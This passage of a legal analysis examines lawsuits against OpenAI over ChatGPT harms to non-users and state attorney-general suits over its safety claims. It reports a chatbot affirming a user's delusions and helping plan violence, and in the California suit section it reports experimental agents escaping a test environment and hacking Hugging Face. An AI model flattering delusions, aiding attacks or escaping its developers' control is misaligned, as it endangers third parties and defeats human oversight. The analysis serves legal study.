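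His first point also fits AI less well than it fits police driving. A sensible officer who reads a rule will usually follow it, so the rule prevents accidents with little further effort. A developer has to train the model to follow the rule, and the training may fail. If it fails often, publishing the rule creates evidence without preventing many injuries.

Still, OpenAI cannot stop writing rules, because it uses them to train and test its models. If it kept writing them but stopped publishing them, plaintiffs could still seek them in discovery, and jurors might wonder why the company had kept them secret. Secrecy would mostly hurt outside researchers and members of the public who want to know how ChatGPT is supposed to behave.

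The more realistic danger is that the rules become vague. Under *Dillenbeck*, courts can admit a specific rule as evidence but not one that merely restates the duty to be careful. A cautious lawyer might advise OpenAI to replace its examples about shoplifters and bomb volumes with a sentence telling the model to use good judgment. That would make the document less useful for training as well as for litigation, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep the examples, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

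Judges can reduce the problem without keeping all the rules from jurors. They can exclude a rule that has little to do with the injury, let the company explain why it set itself a high standard, and give an instruction like the one above. They can also let OpenAI tell the jury that it wrote and published the Model Spec voluntarily, which is some evidence that it took safety seriously. Excluding the document altogether would protect careful companies, but also any company that identified a deadly risk, wrote down the right precaution and made no serious effort to carry it out.

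## Adams v. OpenAI: victims who never used the chatbot

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who spent months talking to ChatGPT. Police say he beat and strangled her in early August 2025 and then killed himself. Her estate says she had never used the chatbot.

Adams's executor, First County Bank, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco in December 2025 (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) described it as the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. James Gates is in a similar position to Adams because someone else typed the questions and he says he suffered the harm.

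### What the Adams estate claims

Soelberg posted several hours of video of his chats on YouTube. In them, ChatGPT told him that he wasn't mentally ill and that people were conspiring against him. It also affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. The estate argues that OpenAI sold a defective product that turned him against his mother. It is suing for strict liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death, according to Daily Journal (2026). It also has a survival claim, which Adams could have brought herself if she had lived.

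Both suits allege that the user came to see a relative as the aggressor and that the chatbot agreed. But the public chats in *Adams* don't discuss killing Adams, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. For now, the estate's case is almost entirely about sycophancy, while Gates also alleges practical help. It helps the estate that nobody doubts how Adams died.

OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and described improvements to ChatGPT, but its statement did not address the merits. There is no public report of a ruling on whether the company owed Adams a duty. When Judge Seeborg let the federal suit by Soelberg's estate continue, he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything, because the state case centers on the killing of Adams and the federal case on her son's suicide. The two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about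 the same chats.

### When a company owes a duty to a stranger

If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, Gates will have to rely on negligence, which means persuading the judge that OpenAI owed him a duty of care.

California's leading recent case on the duty to protect people from others is *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee. Justice Kruger set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or the attacker, or whether something else obliged it to protect the victim. If so, the court then considers whether public policy is a reason to limit that duty. The claim against the Olympic Committee failed at the first step, regardless of whether the abuse was foreseeable.

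The policy factors come from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest injured his hand on a cracked faucet handle that his host knew about. Besides foreseeability, closeness of connection and burden, they include moral blame, the prevention of future harm and the availability of insurance. Under *Brown*, these factors can limit a duty to protect someone but cannot create one.

#### The therapist's duty

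The best-known special relationship of this kind is between a therapist and a patient. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police held Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), Justice Tobriner held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. He wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins" in answer to the objection that this duty would breach patient confidentiality.

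According to 102.5 The Lake, the chat logs in the Gates complaint show that Cheryl Gates treated ChatGPT as a confidant, but that alone does not make OpenAI her therapist. The psychologist had met Poddar and heard the threat himself, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and no employee reads most of what they write. A California statute now also limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Cheryl Gates allegedly said that her husband might poison her. Even a human therapist might have had no duty to warn her husband because of that statement, unless the transcripts also show her planning to kill him.

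#### Creating the danger

Gates has a better argument, because *Brown* concerns defendants who did not contribute to the risk. A company that creates a danger owes the ordinary duty of care in section 1714 of the Civil Code, even without a special relationship. The radio station in *Weirum* was liable on this basis for a crash that its contest helped cause. Gates's negligence claim would therefore be stronger if it rested on what ChatGPT told his wife. If he claimed instead that OpenAI failed to notice her, ban her or warn him, *Brown* would first require him to show a special relationship or another basis for a duty to protect him.

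OpenAI can cite *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Uber Technologies* (2022). Men posing as Uber drivers abducted and sexually assaulted three women, who alleged that the company knew about such schemes and had not warned customers. A California appeals court ruled against the women because Uber had not created the danger. It held that the crime could be foreseeable without being a "necessary component" of Uber's app or its actions. Poisoning is not a necessary component of ChatGPT either. But Uber never gave the attackers advice about the women, so if ChatGPT helped plan the poisoning, its role was much more direct than Uber's.

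If the ordinary duty applies, a judge could still use the *Rowland* factors to make an exception. Two California Supreme Court decisions about people injured through a relative's job suggest how a judge might apply those factors. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), a man developed mesothelioma after often staying with his uncle, who allegedly carried asbestos home from a brake factory. The court held that employers owe a duty to members of a worker's household. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman caught COVID-19 from her husband, who had allegedly caught it at work. The court accepted that this was foreseeable but refused to recognize a duty because of the burden on employers and the potential number of lawsuits.

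A duty of care over detailed help with violence looks more like *Kesner*, because OpenAI already trains its models to refuse such help and only people whom a user physically injured could sue. A duty to prevent every bad consequence of a flattering answer looks more like *Kuciemba*, since almost anyone whose spouse, colleague or neighbor used a chatbot might have a claim. Gates will probably do better on the poison answers than on the conversations about his marriage.

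### What OpenAI allegedly knew

Three other groups of plaintiffs also say that a ChatGPT user hurt or threatened people who had nothing to do with the conversations. Their claims about how much OpenAI knew beforehand differ widely.

#### Florida State University

The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 is at the low end. It killed two people, including Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba. According to PBS, state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information about timing, location, guns and ammunition. Joshi says OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. She is describing a general risk, and OpenAI answers that it could not have known what this gunman planned. A survivor sued the company and more than a dozen affiliates in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

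#### Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had far more specific knowledge. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself. According to one complaint, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". Michigan Public (2026) reported that safety staff allegedly urged management to tell the authorities, but that management only closed the account. Van Rootselaar then opened another account.

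OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting the police and did not, according to Fortune (2026). OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes later suits that accuse executives responsible for public relations of overriding the safety team. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that British Columbia has also sued and makes a similar allegation about the company's leadership.

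These plaintiffs may have trouble showing that the victims were identifiable beforehand. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a juvenile offender who had said he would kill a young child in the neighborhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any particular child. A user who writes about gun violence in general may likewise give OpenAI no particular person to warn. The families can reply that they wanted OpenAI to call the police, who could have acted without a victim's name, but *Thompson* also rejected a duty to warn the police.

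OpenAI's first response, in September 2026, was to ask the federal court in California to dismiss the cases so that they could go ahead in Canada, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The company argued that British Columbia's interest far outweighed California's "generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state". Gates should expect a similar argument for applying North Carolina law.

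#### The stalking case

In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff alleges both prior knowledge and an identifiable victim. She says ChatGPT helped her former boyfriend produce fake psychological reports that he used to harass and humiliate her. Her lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), say OpenAI's own safety system had flagged him earlier. OpenAI says it suspended his account on April 8, 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. Both statements could be true if the company knew of his earlier activity but not of the threat to her.

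Her first claim is negligent entrustment, which depends on whether OpenAI knew or should have known that he was likely to misuse ChatGPT. The usual example is lending a car to a visibly drunk friend. The theory suits her allegations well because OpenAI can withdraw access to ChatGPT at any time, while a car dealer cannot easily take back a car. OpenAI can object that a conversation is not a physical thing to lend.

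Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The temporary order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable, but it shows that someone who never used ChatGPT can get another person's chat logs early in a case. Gates may need his wife's chat logs for his own case.

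#### What Gates alleges

No published account of the Gates complaint mentions an allegation that OpenAI's staff or automated systems flagged his wife's chats before the police became involved. OpenAI told Daily Pioneer that it had provided information to law enforcement "as part of their investigation", which suggests that the investigation had already begun. Unless discovery turns up an earlier flag, Gates has a much weaker basis than the Tumbler Ridge families or Doe for claiming that OpenAI ignored a known danger.

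He can still use the Tumbler Ridge allegations. If OpenAI's software detected a user planning gun violence in June 2025, a jury may wonder why it missed a user planning a poisoning in July. OpenAI can answer that a user who says she is afraid of being poisoned is harder to identify as dangerous, but the earlier detection is still some evidence that monitoring was practical.

### Did ChatGPT cause the illness?

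Unless Gates proves both that someone poisoned him and that ChatGPT's answers were a substantial factor, it doesn't matter how careless OpenAI was.

#### The missing medical evidence

Gates became ill after drinking sodas and energy drinks at home, according to 102.5 The Lake. OpenAI could suggest that caffeine caused his cardiac symptoms and jitteriness, though caffeine is a poor explanation for his severe confusion. A blood test that week might have settled the question, but he did not seek treatment.

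California courts require expert testimony that a medical cause is probable, not just possible. An expert could compare his symptoms with the effects of the drugs listed on the handwritten note and with what police found in the house. The second suspected incident, in August, would help if he had similar symptoms after a similar drink. For some drugs, a hair sample can show exposure weeks or months later, but nothing public suggests that anyone took one.

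The evidence could be enough for a jury without a laboratory result. But an expert who relies on the note to identify the drug must assume that his wife did what she wrote, which is disputed. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case over the same gap in the evidence. If no expert can say that poisoning was probably the cause, OpenAI could win on summary judgment before any jury hears about the Model Spec.

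#### Information that anyone could find

After the Florida State shooting, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available from public sources. It can make the same argument about ChatGPT's answers about poison. Under California's standard jury instruction on causation, conduct is usually not a substantial factor in causing harm if the same harm would have happened without it. That would be the case here if Cheryl Gates would have learned the same facts from a search engine and acted on them in the same way.

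But the availability of the information elsewhere doesn't prove that she would have found, understood and used it, and it doesn't by itself clear whoever supplied it of blame. The argument is strongest for general facts about a plant, which she could have read in a reference book. It is much weaker for dose calculations and a plan written for her own household, if the transcripts contain them.

If her browser history shows that she had already found the same information elsewhere, OpenAI has a good defense, but if she asked only ChatGPT, Gates can argue that it was her main source of advice. OpenAI might reply that someone who researched drugs for almost twelve weeks, as police alleged, would have kept looking after a refusal. Jurors would have to decide whether a refusal in early July would have stopped her, delayed her or sent her to another website.

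The public availability of the information doesn't answer the sycophancy claim, because a reference book doesn't confirm its reader's suspicions. But the effect of ChatGPT's reassurance is harder to prove. Gates would need to show that his wife became more suspicious, or more willing to act, because ChatGPT agreed with her. Dated chats that show her views hardening after its replies would help. If she was already convinced when she first mentioned her marriage, the reassurance may have changed little.

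#### The wife's own decision

OpenAI will probably also argue that Cheryl Gates's intentional act was a superseding cause. Gates cannot easily deny that the act was intentional, because his case depends on it. But under California's standard instruction, OpenAI would also have to prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone was likely to take advantage of the situation it had created to commit this type of act.

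In *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), a doctor allegedly failed to recognize that an eleven-month-old girl's injuries came from beatings and sent her home, where the beatings continued. The California Supreme Court declined to rule as a matter of law that the later violence was a superseding cause, because a correct diagnosis would have revealed the danger of further abuse. Similarly, a safeguard against helping poisoners exists because some users may be poisoners, so it would be odd if a poisoning automatically excused the safeguard's failure.

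OpenAI had written in the Model Spec about users seeking help with violence, so it would struggle to prove that this type of crime was unforeseeable. That argument has a better chance against the sycophancy claim, because most people who receive too much sympathy from a chatbot don't attack their spouses. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI knew that flattery could encourage impulsive acts, but the Adams estate had not yet sued.

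### AB 316 and the autonomous AI defense

California's AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, also bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI could not, for example, tell a jury that it was not responsible because GPT-4o had decided on its own to help.

OpenAI keeps most of its substantive defenses under AB 316, which still lets a defendant present evidence on causation and foreseeability and blame other people. OpenAI could argue that Cheryl Gates caused the illness, that nobody could have predicted her conduct, or that the chatbot's answers made no difference. AB 316 also doesn't make a developer automatically liable, so the plaintiff would still have to prove a defect or negligence.

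AB 316 probably does not govern the 2025 chats directly. It took effect on January 1, 2026, months after the alleged poisoning, and California courts presume that a new statute does not apply to earlier conduct unless the legislature clearly says otherwise. The fact that Gates sued after that date does not settle the question. In *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004), the California Supreme Court explained that a new rule can govern how later trials are run, but not if it changes the legal consequences of past conduct.

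Gates could argue that AB 316 only regulates what a defendant may say at trial, or that it confirmed what the law already was. The second argument is fairly good. A chatbot is not a legal person that can take the blame for its maker, and long before 2026 manufacturers were liable for products that behaved unexpectedly. So even if AB 316 does not apply, OpenAI would gain little by blaming GPT-4o.

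### How a court would divide the damages

If a jury finds OpenAI negligent and Cheryl Gates responsible for a deliberate poisoning, it can assign her a share of the fault even though her husband, James Gates, has not sued her, according to published accounts. The California Supreme Court allowed juries to assign fault to people outside the lawsuit in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992).

Section 1431.2 of the Civil Code, which voters approved in 1986, then treats two kinds of loss differently. Economic losses are measurable costs such as medical bills and lost wages. Non-economic losses include pain and emotional distress. With invented figures, the calculation would go like this:

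1. The jury puts James Gates's economic loss at $1 million and his non-economic loss at $2 million, so the total is $3 million.
2. It assigns 20% of the fault to OpenAI and 80% to Cheryl Gates, and none to him.
3. OpenAI owes the whole economic loss, $1 million, because each wrongdoer remains responsible for all of it.
4. OpenAI owes only its own share of the non-economic loss, which is 20% of $2 million, or $400,000.
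5. OpenAI's total is $1.4 million.

The other $1.6 million is Cheryl Gates's share of the non-economic loss. James Gates could collect it only from her, if he sued her in time and she could pay. OpenAI could try to recover $800,000 from her, because it has paid all of the economic loss but was only 20% at fault.

A 20% share is plausible. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man was attacked in a bar's parking lot, and the jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar for poor security and 5% to the victim. The appeals court held that the bar owed only 20% of the non-economic damages, even though the attacker had acted deliberately.

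The result depends heavily on the legal theory and on which state's law applies:

| Finding, using the same losses | What OpenAI would owe |
|---|---|
| Negligent and 20% at fault, under California law | $1.4 million |
| Deliberately aided the crime, under California law | Probably $3 million |
| Negligent, under North Carolina law | $3 million |
| Careless, but not a substantial factor in the illness | Nothing |

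The second figure follows from *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), in which the California Supreme Court held that people who commit intentional wrongs cannot use section 1431.2 to reduce what they owe. The Tumbler Ridge families' claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting could therefore be worth more than a negligence claim, but it is harder to prove.

The third figure is higher because North Carolina generally makes each wrongdoer responsible for the whole loss. OpenAI might therefore want North Carolina's ban on strict liability and California's rule on dividing damages. OpenAI could ask for both because California judges decide issue by issue which state's law applies.

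The example probably overstates Gates's economic loss, since his medical bills may be small. If the loss were $50,000 and everything else stayed the same, OpenAI would owe $450,000.

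## State attorneys general v. OpenAI: a safety document as a public promise

James Gates has to prove that ChatGPT helped to injure him, but a state attorney general can sue OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about safety without proving that it injured anyone. At least eleven states have brought such suits since June 2026.

### The statements in dispute

| Suit | Main claims | What the state says OpenAI misrepresented |
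|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 1 | Deceptive and unfair practices, public nuisance | That ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, reliable and trustworthy |
| Eight states, October 14 | Consumer deception, plus privacy and other claims in some states | That ChatGPT is safe, trustworthy and suitable for children from 12 or 13 |
| Texas, October 23 | Deceptive practices, breach of a children's online safety law | That ChatGPT is safe and reliable |
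| California, November 16 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | That OpenAI tests dangerous models securely and under close supervision |

In its *Complaint*, Florida mostly attacks OpenAI's advertising. It objects to the company's assurances to parents, to advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It says the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. Florida also argues that ChatGPT causes substantial harm that outweighs its benefits and that the public cannot reasonably avoid. This unfairness claim is closer to the risk-benefit test for a defective design than to an accusation of lying.

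Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately on the same day, two months after Meta settled similar claims. The lawsuits share lawyers and much of their text, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The states accuse OpenAI of maintaining a façade of safety, partly through a nonprofit status that it has largely abandoned and an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. They also argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust by helping some of them plan violence, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported.

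Texas repeated Florida's accusation of a "web of deceit". It wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models, according to Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, pointed out that Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, is running for the US Senate with heavy financial support from Elon Musk, whose AI product competes with ChatGPT. That doesn't make the allegations false, but it makes the suit harder to read as ordinary consumer protection than most of the other states' suits.

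California's suit makes the clearest accusation that OpenAI said one thing and did another. It follows a July 2026 incident in which experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

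Florida mentions OpenAI's "Model Specifications" to argue that a Florida court has jurisdiction over the nonprofit parent, which allegedly publishes them. There is no public report that any state calls the Model Spec itself deceptive. Prosecutors have an obvious reason to target advertisements and age ratings instead, since parents see those and very few read a long document about how a model should rank its instructions.

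OpenAI told the eight states that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect". It answered Texas by asking for rules that apply to the whole industry. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that a spokesperson similarly said California's suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. These are press statements, and OpenAI's court defenses may differ. The point about imperfection fairly answers the charge that ChatGPT sometimes fails, but not the charge that OpenAI led parents to expect otherwise. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether any of the statements was deceptive.

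### Deception without carelessness

Suppose Sears advertised that it had tested its ladders with a 500-pound load when it had used only 300 pounds. Sears deceived its customers even if nobody fell, and even if it was not negligent because a careful company would also have tested with 300. A competitor that sold a much worse ladder and made no claims about it might be negligent without having deceived anyone.

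Broadly, a state has to prove that OpenAI said or left out something likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a matter important to them. It doesn't need to show what a reasonable AI developer would have done. Florida's courts do not require proof that a particular person relied on the statement. Texas requires reliance when consumers sue under its deceptive practices law, but not when the attorney general does. California's attorney general can seek $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law without finding a customer who lost money.

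The states get these advantages because they are protecting the public, mostly with fines and court orders. Florida's deceptive practices statute does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, so someone in Gates's position would have to sue under a different law there to recover money for an illness.

### Is the Model Spec a promise?

Companies can be liable for factual safety claims that turn out to be false. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), a boy was practicing with a golf training device called the Golfing Gizmo when the ball hit him in the head and caused brain damage. The manufacturer had printed "Completely safe ball will not hit player" on the packaging. The California Supreme Court held the manufacturer liable for misrepresentation, among other things. Whether the ball would hit the player was a question of fact, so the manufacturer could not dismiss the claim as sales talk.

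In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar* (2003), a California appeals court distinguished vague praise from factual claims in advertisements for satellite television. It treated "crystal clear" picture quality as sales talk, but held that claims about 50 channels and a seven-day program guide were factual. OpenAI's assertion that safety is "core to our mission" is close to sales talk. An age rating and a pledge of a certain share of computing power are easier to test, though a promise about the future is fraudulent only if the company didn't intend to keep it.

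Most of the Model Spec describes how a model *should* behave. OpenAI never wrote in it that ChatGPT *would not* explain how to hide a poison, and it said openly that its models did not fully comply. A reasonable reader could not take the document as a guarantee like the one on the Golfing Gizmo's box.

The Model Spec could still be the basis for a deception claim, because a stated aim is misleading if the company doesn't have it. If internal records showed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to flatter users because flattery kept them talking, its published instruction against sycophancy would look dishonest. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering update in April 2025 is evidence that it meant the instruction, at least by then.

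OpenAI also makes factual claims about what it does with the Model Spec, such as training and testing its models against it. Its admission that its models do "not yet fully" follow the Spec could be a misleading half-truth, because it suggests that they usually do. If OpenAI knew that GPT-4o routinely gave detailed help with violence, the admission understated the problem. Proving this would take the same internal tests that Gates needs for his negligence claims.

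The admission is probably more useful to the states than any promise in the document. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), the federal appeals court for California considered a children's snack whose box showed fruits it didn't contain. Gerber pointed to the accurate ingredient list on the side. The court said shoppers should not have to check the small print to correct a misleading picture on the front. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not correct a misleading assurance to parents with a caveat in a technical document. The states could use the caveat to show that OpenAI knew about its models' failures when it advertised them as safe.

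The "red-line principles" of October 2025 come closer to a promise because OpenAI described them as commitments. But OpenAI published them too late to have misled anyone before the alleged poisoning.

### Why the UCL is a poor fit for Gates

A UCL claim would once have been easier for Gates. In the 1990s, Nike answered criticism of its Asian factories with press releases and letters saying it treated workers well. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued on behalf of the public, alleging that these statements were false. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations, made to influence customers, are commercial speech and can violate the UCL. Under that ruling, OpenAI's Model Spec is not exempt from the UCL just because it is not an advertisement.

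Kasky did not claim that Nike had harmed him, and at the time he didn't have to. Since voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property as a result of the practice he is suing over.

The loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), customers had bought locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court held that customers who would not otherwise have bought them had lost money. Michael Lines relies on a loss of this kind. In his *Complaint*, he says he paid for ChatGPT Plus from at least May 2024 through June 2025, which would come to about $280 at $20 a month.

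Gates did not use ChatGPT. If his wife paid for a subscription from a joint account, he might argue that part of the money was his, but he would still have to show that he relied on OpenAI's statements. The California Supreme Court held in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) that someone suing over a deceptive statement must have relied on it, though the plaintiff doesn't have to show that it was his only reason for buying or identify a particular advertisement in a long campaign. Gates bought nothing because of what OpenAI said, and may never have seen it.

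His wife's reliance would not help much either. If she had relied on OpenAI's promise in the Model Spec that its chatbot would refuse to help poison someone, she would have gone elsewhere.

California law sometimes protects a person who never saw the false statement. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), several school districts allegedly wrote glowing references for an administrator although they knew of sexual misconduct complaints against him. Another district hired him, and a 13-year-old student said he molested her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the districts that wrote the references, though she had never read them, because the district that hired him had relied on them. Hers was a misrepresentation claim for a physical injury, so the UCL's limits on monetary relief would not apply to a claim like it. Gates would still need to show that someone else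 relied on OpenAI's statements and exposed him to danger as a result. The published accounts describe no such person.

He could avoid having to prove reliance by calling OpenAI's conduct "unfair" or "unlawful" instead of deceptive. The *Tobacco II* court recognized that reliance doesn't apply to many unfair practices. He would then have to show that the conduct itself cost him money, perhaps in medical bills or lost wages, and a court might think that an injury claim belongs in tort law. For the "unlawful" theory, he would also need a law that OpenAI broke. Lines bases his "unlawful" theory on the crime of aiding a suicide and his "unfair" theory on the rules against practicing medicine without a license, but neither has much to do with a poisoning.

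Gates would also gain little by winning, since the UCL offers no damages. Under *Kwikset*, he could still ask for an injunction, but OpenAI has retired GPT-4o. To get an order covering its current models, he would need evidence that they have the same problem.

### Taking on the job of protecting people

Negligent undertaking, the claim that a defendant volunteered to protect others and did so carelessly, might seem to suit Gates better because it doesn't always require reliance.

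In *Lines*, however, the claim is only against Altman. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, says GPT-4o supported his belief that he was Jesus Christ and encouraged his suicide attempt in March 2025. His lawyers make much the same allegations as the Raines about the rushed launch of GPT-4o, but use them to argue that Altman took over the job of making the model safe, which OpenAI had given to its internal teams, and did it badly. They say one result was a Model Spec "littered with inconsistencies" in which OpenAI had cut the list of banned topics to two.

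Aiming this claim at Altman makes good legal sense. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), the California Supreme Court explained that the defendant must have undertaken to provide someone else with a service of a kind needed to protect third parties. Altman arguably took over a duty that belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI, by contrast, is performing its own duty when it makes its product safer, and ordinary negligence law already covers that.

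*Artiglio* also shows how closely courts examine what the defendant agreed to do. Dow Chemical had researched the safety of silicone for Dow Corning, which it partly owned. Women with Dow Corning breast implants sued Dow Chemical for doing the research carelessly. The court ruled against them because Dow Chemical had not taken on the job of making sure the implants were safe.

Publishing the Model Spec is unlikely to be an undertaking in itself, because a written rule against helping people commit violence protects nobody until OpenAI trains or monitors the model accordingly. The document could still help define what OpenAI was trying to do when it trained ChatGPT. A rule against giving detailed help with violence is meant to protect the people users might attack, so OpenAI could not easily say that its safeguards were only for its customers.

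Gates would also have to show that the careless work increased the danger to him, that the defendant had taken over someone else's duty to protect him, or that he was hurt because someone relied on the work. Reliance is again a problem. Showing increased danger depends on whether ChatGPT made his wife more dangerous, which was also the difficulty under *Paz*.

No published account says whether Gates pleads negligent undertaking. He probably does, because Tech Justice Law seems to reuse this claim. For example, a sentence about Altman in the *Lines* complaint refers to "Sam's death", although the plaintiff is named Michael and survived. If Gates makes the same claim, he will have to adapt it, because the duty that Altman allegedly took over in *Lines* was a duty to consumers, and Gates was not a consumer.

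### What SB 53 covers

California has made some developers' safety documents legally binding. As enacted, most of SB 53's duties apply to companies that train the models requiring the most computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

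SB 53 takes an approach close to the theory in the state suits, but it removes the dispute over whether a safety document is a promise. The law requires a covered developer to follow its own framework, so the developer cannot call the framework an aspiration.

The Model Spec is a different document from the framework that SB 53 requires. The framework has to cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as through help with a biological weapon or an AI system escaping its developer's control. The law does not require a developer to publish general rules for how its chatbot talks to users. A rule in the Model Spec might come under SB 53 if OpenAI's framework listed it as a safeguard against a catastrophe,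 but the rules on flattery and ordinary poisons are unlikely to qualify.

SB 53 would not help Gates in any case, because it took effect after the alleged chats and only the attorney general can seek its penalties. Legislators could extend its ban on false statements to documents like the Model Spec. OpenAI would then risk a fine if it lied about how well ChatGPT follows the Model Spec, but a person ChatGPT helped injure would still have to sue for damages under tort law.
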